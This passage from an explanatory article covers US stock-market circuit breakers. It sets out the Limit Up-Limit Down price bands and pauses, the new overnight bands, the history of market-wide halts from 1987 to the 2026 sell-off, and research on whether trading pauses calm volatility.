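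Blocking trades outside the band also interrupts the chain of stop-loss orders that helped to drive prices down on 6 May. Under LULD, a stop-loss sale in the $25 stock cannot go through below $23.75, so it cannot trigger orders set at $23 or $22 while the band holds. A firm considering buying into a fall also has less reason to fear that an exchange will cancel its purchase afterwards, because the band blocks the worst trades.

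A price band also blocks legitimate trades when a stock's value has changed. If the company in the example has just lost a lawsuit and its shares are now worth $20, the $23.50 bid is above their value, but the band still blocks the trade and sellers have to wait for the reopening auction. A breaker triggered by trades would have let the price move before pausing trading.

The plan addresses this by using the limit state and the pause for different problems. The limit state is for brief gaps in liquidity, which should close within seconds once someone notices a cheap offer. The pause is for what the SEC, in the 2012 approval that Moise quotes, called "more fundamental price moves". A fifteen-second cutoff separates the two only crudely. Buyers who have not yet read the news may take a fair-looking offer in half a second, while a real shortage of buyers in a small stock can last for minutes.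 Researchers also disagree about whether trading is better after a pause.

### Limit states and pauses in 2025

In its annual counts, the committee reported 97,195 limit states for 2025, 29% more than in 2024, and 10,763 pauses. Pauses equaled 11.1% of limit states, compared with 11.7% the year before.

| Time of day, 2025 | Limit states | Pauses | Pauses per 100 limit states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 9:45 a.m. | 15,111 | 1,823 | 12.1 |
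| 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 79,314 | 8,577 | 10.8 |
| 3:35 to 4:00 p.m. | 2,770 | 363 | 13.1 |
| Whole day | 97,195 | 10,763 | 11.1 |

With nearly 10,800 securities in the plan, the total comes to about one pause per security for the year. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more make up 41% of all securities but account for roughly two-thirds of the pauses. The thousand or so companies in Tier 1 together averaged about 21 limit states a day and less than one pause every two days. Only about one in fifty of their limit states became a pause, compared with more than one in ten for those Tier 2 shares. That fits the purpose of the 15 seconds, because many more traders follow a large company and can quickly take a cheap offer.

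About 86,000 limit states ended without a pause over the year. No official had to act on them, and an ordinary investor would not have noticed most of them. If the rule had paused a stock as soon as its price reached the band, the exchanges would have stopped trading far more often, though fewer than 97,000 times. A paused stock cannot enter another limit state for five minutes.

The count does not show that nine in ten sudden faults clear themselves within 15 seconds. A limit state ends when someone buys the shares on offer, which is a recovery of sorts, but it also ends when the sellers cancel their orders, and the committee's totals do not separate the two. Many limit states probably involved no fault, since a small company's shares can easily move 10% on a normal busy morning.

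Limit states also come in clusters. In 2024 there were 28 cases in which a Tier 1 company's quotes were exceptionally unstable from second to second for a day. The stock entered an average of 135 limit states on each of those days. These cases produced about half of all limit states in Tier 1 companies that year, but only about a dozen pauses. A stock that hits its band six times and pauses on the seventh adds six successes and one failure to the count, though a trader would call it one episode. The share of episodes that cleared up without a pause must therefore be lower than 89%, but nobody can calculate how much lower from annual totals.

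The figures also don't show what would have happened without the band. Some prices would have bounced back in a second anyway. In other cases the band may have caused the recovery by holding the price in place long enough for buyers to arrive. Traders also know that a pause is coming if nobody acts, which may bring in buyers or frighten off sellers. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare similar stocks with and without bands on the same day, but since 2013 the plan has covered practically all listed shares.

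The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration for 2025, but its members are the exchanges and FINRA, which run the system. They gave too little attention to a rise in their own figures for Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, where midday limit states increased by 59% in a year, from 127 to about 202 a day. A general rise in quote volatility cannot explain the increase, because the average volatility of quotes in Tier 2 company shares fell slightly. A few very disturbed stocks might explain it, since limit states cluster strongly.

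### How the rule changed between 2015 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening, LULD paused trading in hundreds of securities. Donohue had warned in 2010 that pauses in single stocks could disrupt trading in the index as a whole, and that morning is the usual example. SPY, an S&P 500 index fund, keeps trading when some of its stocks are paused, but arbitrageurs then cannot trade those stocks to keep the fund's price in line with its holdings. Moise suggests that pauses may have broken the link between the fund's price and its holdings that day, and argues that the fund's price can jump when the paused stocks reopen.

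The opening was a weak point in the plan because there are no recent trades to average. The first reference price of the day is normally the price in the listing exchange's opening auction, but some securities attract no trades in that auction and open with only a bid and an offer. The plan originally used the midpoint between those two quotes, which can be very far apart early in the morning.

A Tier 1 stock that closed at $29.50 might have opened the next day with a bid at $20 and an offer at $30, for a midpoint of $25. Bands at that time were twice as wide in the first fifteen minutes, so the stock's band would have run from $22.50 to $27.50, entirely below the previous day's close. Buyers willing to pay $29 could have bid no more than $27.50, nobody would have sold to them at that price, and after 15 seconds trading would have paused in a stock whose value had hardly changed.

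Amendment 10, which the SEC approved in April 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. In the example, the band would then have run from $26.55 to $32.45, with the true price near the middle. *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, a study by Hughes that the SEC published, found that trading pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the amendment took effect. The reduction was larger in Tier 2 than in Tier 1, and larger in the first half-hour than later in the day.

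A calmer market can also reduce the number of pauses, so a lower total alone would prove little. Where and when the pauses fell is better evidence. The amendment changed only the treatment of securities that do not trade in the opening auction. Those are mostly thinly traded, which puts them in Tier 2, and a bad reference price at 9:30 causes pauses in the minutes that follow. Pauses fell most in Tier 2 and in those minutes. The drop is also striking because the amendment did not change the percentages or the length of the pause. Most of the pauses had come from a poor choice of starting price.

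The SEC made the plan permanent on 11 April 2019, almost seven years after approving the pilot. By then the exchanges and the SEC's economists had concluded from the pilot's data that LULD dampened volatility. The same amendment, the eighteenth, ended the double-width bands in the first 15 minutes of the day and, for Tier 2 securities above $3, in the last 25 minutes. It also required the exchanges to report on the plan every year, which is why figures for 2025 are available.

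The narrower bands took effect on 24 February 2020, just as share prices began to collapse over COVID-19. Moise counted the Tier 1 securities that entered a limit state each day. In the opening period there were none in the first weeks of 2020, but from 24 February to the end of April the daily counts added up to 237 at the upper edge of the band and 384 at the lower. The totals also rose from 5 to 840 at the upper edge and from 2 to 525 at the lower during the rest of the day, for which the Tier 1 bands had not changed. The turmoil was clearly responsible for most of the increase, and it obscures any effect of the new rule.

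### Fixed bands for overnight trading

LULD was written for regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In December 2026 some exchanges planned to start overnight trading, which four private trading systems already offered. According to the SEC staff figures in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), overnight trading made up about 0.9% of share volume on an average day, after growing 359% in a year. The SEC gave five exchanges conditional approval to trade overnight. MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca would begin on the night of Sunday 6 December.

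The exchanges expected price bands for the new session to start on the same date. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on 5 August, covers the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time. The listing exchange sets fixed overnight bands before trading begins, using the official closing price and the last ordinary-sized sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If the $25 stock reports good results after the close and trades at $28 by 7:45, its overnight band runs from $20 to $33.60. That range is $13.60 wide, compared with $2.50 during the day.

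The overnight bands are even looser for cheap stocks because they have a minimum width. Each edge must be at least $3 from the reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1. For a $10 stock, 20% is only $2, so the $3 minimum applies and the band runs from $7 to $13. For a $2 stock, the lower edge would be –$1. The rule therefore sets no effective floor for stocks under $3, and an order to sell one could still trade at a penny. The exchanges chose the minimum to keep bands on cheap stocks from shrinking to a few cents, but a smaller minimum would also have done that.

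Overnight, when a price reaches the edge of its band, venues refuse to trade outside the band but do not pause trading. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), which the SEC approved, the exchanges explain that a pause works because an auction follows it, and they doubt that there would be enough orders at night for a good auction. If sellers keep trying to trade outside the band, the listing exchange may halt the stock until the night session ends.

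At night, then, a rule blocks trades and an official decides on halts. During the day, if buyers and sellers persist in a new price, trading can move there within about five minutes. At night the band stays in place until 4 a.m. unless an official steps in, and even then trading stops instead of moving to the new price. The exchanges accept that this may keep prices from reflecting news. They ended the night bands at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the market opens, and they wanted prices to respond freely. Stocks have no LULD band from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m.

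The exchanges used data from Blue Ocean, one of the private systems, to estimate how often the overnight bands would matter. On an average night, the bands would affect no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks, which together make up less than 0.1% of volume. The exchanges acknowledge in the filing that the estimate has a weakness, because Blue Ocean rejects orders more than 20% away from its own reference price and so has no records of trades beyond that point. They instead counted stocks that moved 18%, assuming that orders near the limit would show the pressure on it. This approach is reasonable for ordinary nights, but much less useful for the nights the bands exist for, when a war or a bank failure sends thousands of investors to a market with few buyers.

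The exchanges describe the overnight rules as temporary. They plan to collect data during 2027 and have a second version in place by that year's fourth quarter. In that version the processors would calculate the bands, the percentages might be lower and might differ between tiers, and a band would slide if the price stayed at its edge for long enough. A stock could then reach a new price during the night without a halt or an auction.

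## Halts of the whole market

LULD applies to one stock at a time. A separate rule, dating from 1988, can stop trading in all United States shares and share options at once. Regulators and exchanges have reset its thresholds three times. The rule stopped a working market in 1997 because the thresholds were too low, and by 2010 they were too high for the flash crash to trigger it.

### The crash of 1987 and the first rule

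On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The next day put more strain on the trading system. By midday, exchanges had stopped trading in one stock after another because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), rumours spread that some clearinghouses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade get what they are owed, were in trouble. A general breakdown of credit therefore looked possible until prices rallied that afternoon.

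In January 1988, a presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady argued that trading stops anyway in a bad enough crash, because buyers disappear and systems fail. It preferred a planned halt to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This argument holds even if a halt calms nobody. When the SEC approved the first rule in October 1988, it also wanted to give investors time to take in the news and buyers time to return. It did not expect halts to keep prices from reaching a new level.

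The rule stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, then about 12%, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, then about 19%. The President's Working Group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near those percentages, but the exchanges did not change them for more than eight years, while the Dow roughly tripled. By late 1996 a fall of only 4.1% would have triggered the first halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges halved the length of the halts in July 1996 and raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997.

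### 27 October 1997

The rule halted trading for the first time on Monday 27 October 1997, when a financial crisis in Asia set off heavy selling in New York. The Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow kept falling and reached the second threshold by 3:30. This triggered a one-hour halt, which lasted through the 4:00 close. The Dow finished 554 points down. The next morning it fell another 188 points, then rallied to close 337 points up.

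The Dow had closed at 7,715 the Friday before, so 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. Falls that large had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. The original 12% threshold for the first halt would have required a fall of about 926 points, far more than the Dow lost all day.

The staff of the President's Working Group concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. Brokers had enough money, systems were keeping up and most orders were going through without delay. Most traders waited for the half-hour to pass. When trading resumed, 90% of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE reopened within seven minutes, half the time they had taken on an ordinary morning four days earlier.

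The prospect of a second halt may have made the fall worse. S&P 500 stocks fell 0.10% a minute between 3:06 and 3:30, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), for which staff interviewed traders at twelve brokers and three fund groups, suggests that investors hurried to sell before the market closed early. Many may have turned to futures, which were quicker to trade, and share prices then followed futures down. The staff of the President's Working Group was more cautious, because the steepest one-minute falls were scattered through the interval and prices fell more slowly just before 3:30, when a rush to sell should have peaked.

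The early close could also have left some firms with severe losses if it had fallen on an expiry date. Most derivatives did not expire that day, so few firms had positions that they urgently needed to adjust.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched the halt thresholds from points to percentages of the Dow and more than doubled the first one. They also ruled out first-level halts from 2:30 p.m. so that trading could continue to a normal close.

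### Why the rule did nothing in 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow was down about 9% at 2:47 p.m., when only a 20% fall would have halted trading. Under the 1998 rule, a 10% fall did not trigger a halt after 2:30, because the exchanges had removed that threshold for the last ninety minutes of each session to avoid another early close. A 20% fall would have closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out this rule, but it also gives the usual explanation that trading continued because the fall stopped short of 10%.

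With today's 7% threshold, trading would probably have stopped at around 2:45. The S&P 500 was down 4.35% at 2:40, and the E-mini then lost about another 5%. A halt would have come before Accenture traded at a penny but, like one ordered by hand, it could have stopped trading just as buyers were returning.

### The redesign of 2012

The SEC approved new market-wide rules on 31 May 2012, the same day as the LULD pilot.

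| Rules from | Index | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points: 1 hour | 400 points: 2 hours | None |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%: 1 hour, or 30 minutes from 2:00 p.m.; no halt from 2:30 | 20%: 2 hours, 1 hour from 1:00 p.m., rest of the day from 2:00 | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%: 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. | 13%: 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. | 20%: rest of the day |

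The first two halts can each happen only once a day, so after a 7% halt, the index has to be down 13% before trading stops again. The 3:25 cut-off leaves time for a 15-minute halt and a reopening before the close. It also allows these halts during nearly an hour of the afternoon that the 1998 rule left out.

The S&P 500 replaced the Dow because it is much broader and because the E-mini and SPY follow it, which makes it easier to coordinate halts in shares and futures. The exchanges could have used the price of the E-mini or SPY directly, but the price of a single product is much easier to disturb than an average of 500 share prices. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second.

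The thresholds are now recalculated every day instead of every quarter. On 4 November 2026 the S&P 500 closed at 7,688.62, so the three thresholds for the next day were about 7,150, 6,689 and 6,151. In the 1990s the thresholds were fixed in points, so each one represented a smaller percentage fall as prices rose. Daily recalculation prevents this.

### From the index to the halt

Each morning at 7:00 and again at 8:00, one of the two data processors that serve LULD calculates the day's three thresholds. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which owns the S&P 500, calculates the index at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London. From 9:30 the processor receives a new value every second through Cboe, an exchange company. Once the index is down 7%, the processor sends a message that the first threshold has been crossed. The listing exchanges then send halt messages one security at a time, for more than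 9,000 symbols. Options exchanges must also stop trading, and in March 2020 they halted about 900,000 separate contracts.

After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges send resume messages and hold reopening auctions. Other venues wait for a stock's LULD price band before they trade it, so in practice they cannot start until the listing exchange has reopened it.

When a market-wide halt looked likely in March 2020, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearinghouses, and kept it open until every stock was trading again. Nobody on the call had to approve a halt in shares.

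The MWCB Working Group called the calculation of the index a "single point of failure". S&P Dow Jones Indices checks its three data centres against one another, but all three belong to the same company. The company said it intended to have an independent firm calculate the index as a backup.

### March 2020

No fall reached the 2012 thresholds for almost eight years. Then COVID-19 triggered four halts in eight trading days, all at the 7% level.

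| Date | Trading halted | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | –8.01% | –7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | –9.58% | –9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | –12.18% | –12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | –9.83% | –5.2% |

The first halt came after oil prices collapsed over the weekend, the second after the declaration of a pandemic, and the third the morning after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero. Before the fourth, however, the market rose at the open and then declined gradually from about 10:45.

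On 16 March trading stopped one second after it began, before most S&P 500 stocks had opened on their listing exchanges. The index could already register a 7% fall, probably because since 2015 its owner has used prices from all venues, not only the listing exchange. Selling continued after the restart, and the index came within a percentage point of the second threshold.

On each of the three mornings, the E-mini had fallen by the CME's overnight limit of 5% and could not trade any lower. Traders therefore knew that shares would open at least 5% down, but could not tell from the E-mini whether the fall would reach 7%.

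Some exchanges accepted orders during the halt, while Cboe's BZX exchange rejected new orders in the stocks it listed until five minutes before the halt ended. Trading firms said differences like this caused some uncertainty at first. By 18 March the firms had been through three halts in little more than a week, and stocks reopened faster that day than after any of the earlier halts.

### The halt by telephone at the CME

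The CME did not subscribe to the data feeds that carried the halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt from the NYSE on the conference call and then stopped trading in share-index products by hand, about a minute after trading in shares had stopped. In 2010 the CME's own system had paused the E-mini in less than a second.

About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded at the CME in those four gaps, very few compared with the 27,000 E-minis that high-frequency traders alone exchanged in fourteen seconds on 6 May 2010. The greater concern is that traders who received the halt messages had about a minute to trade futures with anyone who had not yet heard. The CME let all these trades stand.

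The options exchanges received the messages electronically, so they were late for a different reason. They cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts, about 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's options exchanges. A trader who had bought futures and sold options against them during the delay could have been left with only the futures. Nasdaq later changed its systems to remove the delay.

Two other changes brought futures and shares closer together. They took effect on 12 October 2020, at the suggestion of an industry task force:

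- The CME widened its overnight limit on the main share-index futures from 5% to 7%, so the E-mini can now fall as far before the open as the S&P 500 can before a halt.
- Futures restart ten minutes into a market-wide halt, which gives buyers and sellers of shares five minutes of futures prices before their own auctions.

Neither change replaced the telephone call with a data feed.

### The working group's verdict

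The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA in September 2020 to study the four halts. Their working group had advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. It concluded in March 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". It recommended keeping the thresholds, the 15-minute halt and the S&P 500 as the reference index.

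The exchanges were judging a rule that they had proposed and operated themselves, and they took advice from firms that trade under it. They had the best data and knew from practice how the halts worked, but they had little reason to look for faults in the basic design. Their findings are most convincing on the mechanics of the halts. All the S&P 500 stocks had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. At most three of them were in an LULD pause before the halt on any of the four days, so the index was not based on old prices.

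The group also found that the reopening auctions were smaller than ordinary opening auctions, but that on the three mornings with halts the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as the opening auctions in January 2020. That is a lenient test, because investors were trading far more in March. Before the open on the four halt days, they traded roughly five to nine times as many SPY shares as in January. After the restarts on every halt day except 18 March, more stocks hit the upper edge of their price bands than the lower, which suggests that prices often rebounded.

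The claim that the halts calmed the market is weaker. The group measured how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer moved from one second to the next, and found that these movements shrank after trading resumed. In one passage it wrote that volatility settled near the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks, with only ETFs close to January's level, but in its conclusions it wrote that volatility in the market as a whole settled at January's level.

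The SEC did not accept this part of the argument. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), it points out that share prices usually move most just after the open and settle as the day goes on, so a halt at 9:34 would seem to calm the market on almost any day. Three of the four halts came so early that there was hardly any trading to compare with what followed. On 18 March, the one day with enough earlier trading for a comparison, the group's charts appeared to show volatility rising in some securities after the halt. The SEC called the evidence on volatility "not conclusive", though it agreed that the halts did not appear to have done harm.

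The group also considered whether a halt made sense so soon after the open, which some members of the earlier task force had doubted after 9 March. The group discussed starting the rule at 9:45, or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes, but decided against both because the opening minutes are often the most volatile and traders now knew the existing rule. An SEC advisory subcommittee had suggested in 2016 returning the first threshold to 10%, citing China's experience with market-wide halts. The working group saw no need for this. Since 1962 the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days, four of them in March 2020.

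### Permanent rules and the years since

The SEC made the rules permanent on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot was due to expire. It had held up the NYSE's first proposal because that proposal included no continuing check on whether the design still suited the market. The final version requires the exchanges to send the SEC a report within six months of any halt. They must also review the rules after any fall of more than 5%, or after a change to the way stocks reopen. Certain trading firms must take part in a test every year and confirm that they can process the messages. These duties address the failure of the 1990s, when the exchanges took years to change thresholds that were widely known to be out of date.

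Tests can also find faults in parts of the rule that have never operated. No fall has reached 13%, let alone 20%, since 2012. While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, the exchanges discovered that after a 20% halt one of the data processors would have rejected the official closing prices sent by the listing exchanges. They also found that their plans for opening the next day differed. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four halts.

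The closest the market has come to a halt since then was on 4 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell about 6% after President Trump announced new tariffs. The fall was a percentage point short of the threshold but large enough to require a review under the 2022 rules. The exchanges have to report to the SEC only if they recommend a change.

In November 2026 a sell-off in AI companies again raised the possibility of a halt. On 5 November, Lanz's *S&P 500 Plunges, Wall Street Fears Circuit Breaker* reported that the S&P 500 had fallen as much as 3.8% during the day and that trading would stop if it reached 7,150.41. The index closed at 7,353.73, down 4.4%, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. Protos' *LIVE* reported that South Korea's market-wide circuit breakers did stop trading during the sell-off.

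Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its record by 20 November. A one-day loss of that size would have halted trading, but this one built up over weeks, and the rule measures each day's fall from the previous day's close.

The rule also doesn't apply to rises, however fast. On Monday 23 November, after the chip company Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, futures on the Nasdaq-100 index hit the CME's 7% upper limit at about 9:20 a.m., according to the crypto news site CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026). Shares opened as usual ten minutes later, and the S&P 500 gained 5.34% on the day.

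## What studies find about trading after a pause

A stock that has just come out of a trading pause is usually more volatile than one that never paused. This is poor evidence against pauses, because a pause starts only after a price has moved sharply, often in response to news or a rush of buy or sell orders. The next half-hour would probably have been volatile even without the pause.

Comparing stocks that paused with stocks that did not can be misleading. Using data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) found in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* that stocks that paused at the opening were about 17% more volatile over the next half-hour than stocks that opened on time, even after allowing for the company, the date, the previous day's volatility and several other differences. When they used a method designed to isolate the effect of the pause, they estimated from the same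 data that pauses made stocks about 31% less volatile.

Researchers can't observe the same minute in the same stock both with and without a pause, so they have to find a substitute, and much of the disagreement about pauses comes from the substitute they choose. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts in single stocks on the NYSE with "pseudo-halts", periods of ordinary trading in the same stock at a similar time, after a similar price move. Volume and volatility were higher after the real halts. But officials chose when to halt trading, and they may have done so because they knew that news was coming, while letting trading continue after an equally large move when they knew of none.

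Abad and Pascual (2010) studied automatically triggered pauses on the Spanish exchange, so no official's judgement affected the comparison. Trading stayed unsettled for about 90 minutes after a pause. However, they had no suitable comparison group and did not claim that the pauses caused this.

### Extreme prices and cancelled trades

LULD is supposed to prevent trades at absurd prices, so one test is whether such trades became rarer. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, a study published by the SEC, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang looked at large reversals, in which a stock's trade price jumps and soon springs back. A price that returns so quickly probably never reflected news. Large reversals were less common under LULD than before the first single-stock breakers. There was also some evidence that LULD did better than the 2010 breakers, but that result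 depended on the method.

The drop from the years before any breakers is believable partly because the price bands almost guarantee it, though a calmer market may also explain some of it. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) found a similar pattern for the 2010 breakers in data from 2009 to 2012. Extreme price moves became rarer, but prices became less efficient because they moved too little in response to what traders knew.

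The SEC had also thought LULD might reduce clearly erroneous trades. Moise and Flaherty (2017) tested this in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Their trading records showed which trades were cancelled but not why, so they used all cancelled trades as a proxy for erroneous ones.

In June and July 2013, when only Tier 1 securities had bands, trade cancellations were less common than under the 2010 breakers. They also fell in Tier 2, where LULD did not yet apply, so the bands cannot explain the whole drop. From May to August 2014, when every stock had a band all day, cancellations were more common than under the 2010 breakers. From the first LULD period to the second, the average number of cancelled trades per security per day rose from 0.008 to 0.015 in Tier 1 and from 0.002 to 0.007 in Tier 2.

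This gives no support to the hope that LULD would cut errors. It doesn't show that the bands failed either, because the count includes cancellations for any other reason and each period lasted only two to four months. Moise and Flaherty point out that, for Tier 1 stocks above $50 and Tier 2 stocks above $25, the bands were wider than the thresholds at which exchanges could cancel a trade. A trade could therefore stay inside the band and still count as clearly erroneous. The reference price also lags behind a fast market, which can leave the band in the wrong place.

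Pauses became much more common in small stocks. Tier 2 securities went from 0.49 pauses a day under the 2010 breakers to 29.19 in the summer of 2014, while Tier 1 securities went from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of the increase occurred because the old breakers did not operate before 9:45 a.m. About 24% of the Tier 2 pauses in 2014 came in the first fifteen minutes of trading, and another 36% came in the five minutes after 9:45, when the price bands then in force narrowed by half. Many of these pauses probably came from poor opening reference prices, a fault that Amendment 10 later corrected.

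In a doctoral thesis, Xiong (2024) found that volatility after pauses rose once the amendment had removed most of the needless ones, most likely because the remaining pauses were in stocks with real trouble. The pauses themselves worked as before, but comparing average volatility after pauses would have made them seem to have become more harmful.

Moise and Flaherty also checked whether pauses followed real changes in value. They compared the last trade before a stock's first pause of the day with its price one minute after trading resumed from its last pause. For 87% of Tier 1 pauses in the 2014 period, the later price was within 5% of the earlier one, which they took as a sign of a temporary gap in liquidity. In Tier 2, where they allowed 10%, the price was within that range for 46% of pauses and outside it for 1%. They counted the other 53% separately because trading before those pauses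 had been so light.

If most pauses end with the price back where it was, the 15-second limit state is often too short to clear up a gap. But the test is generous, because a stock whose last trade before the pause was already near the edge of the band would count as having recovered if it reopened at that price and stayed there. The Tier 1 figure also rests on only about sixteen pauses, or 0.21 a day over that period.

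### Nasdaq trading before and after the rule

The most detailed study of American pauses is *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017), later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Hautsch and Horvath collected all 1,513 pauses in Nasdaq stocks between June 2010 and June 2014. To measure volatility minute by minute, they kept only stocks that traded steadily before and after the pause. They also dropped any pause within two hours of the next one, which left 195 pauses in 166 stocks.

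A pause in the United States applies on every exchange at once, so the study could not compare a paused stock with the same stock on another exchange. European listings would not have helped, because trading hours there barely overlap with those in New York. The study instead used the period from January 2009 to May 2010, before any single-stock breakers existed, and found 1,755 occasions when the same stocks had moved more than 5% in five minutes, an average of nine for each pause.

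They then compared changes in volatility rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a stock's volatility rose from 40% an hour before a pause to 200% just after it, but only from 40% to 120% around a similar move in 2009. Volatility rose by 160 points with the pause and 80 without it, so the method attributes the 80-point difference to the pause.

Hautsch and Horvath found that volatility and trading volume were both about twice as high after a pause as after a similar price move without one. Volatility stayed higher for about half an hour. The gap between the best bid and the best offer was about 20% wider for the following hour, which makes trading more expensive. They concluded that pauses acted as "volatility amplifiers". Some of the difference appeared before the pause began, when traders could see it coming.

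The choice of comparison moves probably exaggerates the effect. The 195 pauses are spread fairly evenly over the four years, so well over half of them probably came under the 2010 breakers, which required a move of 10%, as did many of the later Tier 2 bands. But a move of just over 5% was enough to enter the comparison group, and moves were matched by stock and direction, not by size. If the paused stocks had larger shocks, rougher trading afterwards would be expected even without a pause.

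The two periods may also have differed in other ways. Hautsch and Horvath found no statistically significant differences in average spreads, volume or volatility. Daily volatility averaged 19.9% before the rule and 23.4% after it. Similar averages suggest that ordinary days were comparable, but they don't show that the sharp moves of 2009 had the same causes as those of 2013, or that the same kinds of firm were trading.

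### Tokyo's thresholds in yen

Kasahara and Yamada used an unusual feature of the Tokyo exchange's rules to avoid comparing different years. The exchange opens at 9:00 a.m. with an auction. If the price that would match the orders is too far from the previous close, the stock does not open. The exchange keeps collecting orders and widens the permitted range every three minutes, and trading starts as soon as the matching price falls inside it. Half of these pauses last three minutes or less.

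The exchange sets the range in yen rather than as a percentage. It is 15 yen for a stock priced from 700 to just under 1,000 yen, and 30 yen for one priced from 1,000 to just under 1,500. A stock that closed at 990 yen therefore pauses if it moves more than about 1.5%, but one that closed at 1,010 yen can move almost 3% without pausing. If both fall 2% overnight, only the first pauses. The 20-yen difference in price should otherwise have little effect on how the two stocks trade, so the threshold assigns pauses almost at random. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

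The calculation has two steps. The data covered 500 of the largest listed companies from January 2014 to March 2021, with 77,528 pauses at the opening. Each extra percentage point between the previous close and the threshold made a pause about 8.3 percentage points less likely. It also went with about 3.1% more volatility in the first half-hour of trading. If the distance affects volatility only by making a pause more or less likely, the effect of a pause is the second number divided by the first:

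0.031 ÷ (–0.083) ≈ –0.37

Volatility is measured in logarithms, so an effect of –0.37 means that a pause left volatility about 31% lower than it would have been (e^–0.37 ≈ 0.69). The reduction shrank to about 10% in a half-hour that began 90 minutes after the opening.

Bid-ask spreads narrowed by 7.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with an average spread of about 17 basis points. The value of trading and the depth of the order book did not change significantly once other differences between stocks were taken into account.

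The estimate for spreads is less reliable than the one for volatility. Exchanges set a minimum step between prices, and one step is a larger percentage of the price for a low-priced stock. Without an adjustment for this, pauses appeared to narrow spreads by 50 basis points, which is impossible because the average spread is only 17. The estimate fell to 8.5 with the adjustment and 7.6 with further controls. Most of the original estimate therefore came from price steps, and a small error in the adjustment could still matter. The volatility estimate changed much less, from a 42% reduction with no controls to 31% with all of them. It also held up in samples that excluded stocks below 500 yen or included only the hundred largest.

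The method measures the effect only for stocks where the threshold determined whether trading paused. A company whose shares are down 12% after a profit warning pauses whether its limit is 1.5% or 3%, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The 31% applies to fairly small moves in large companies. It also covers only pauses at the opening, which made up 86% of Tokyo's pauses in these stocks.

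The Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo exchange, supplied the data and published the study in its working-paper series. Both authors work at universities and state that the views are their own. The group would benefit from a finding that its pauses work, and outsiders need its data to check the calculations.

### Prices during a pause

The orders that traders enter, change and cancel during a pause reveal what they think the stock is worth. Economists call this process price discovery. If it works during a pause, the stock should reopen close to the price at which it later settles.

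Hautsch and Horvath calculated the price at which the waiting orders would have matched at each moment of the five-minute pause. They defined the settled price as the first level after the pause that lasted at least ten minutes without a clear trend. When a stock had jumped, this implied price had covered a little under 60% of the distance to the settled price after thirty seconds and, on average, all of it after one minute. When stocks jumped in 2009 and early 2010 without a pause, their prices took about four minutes to reach a settled price.

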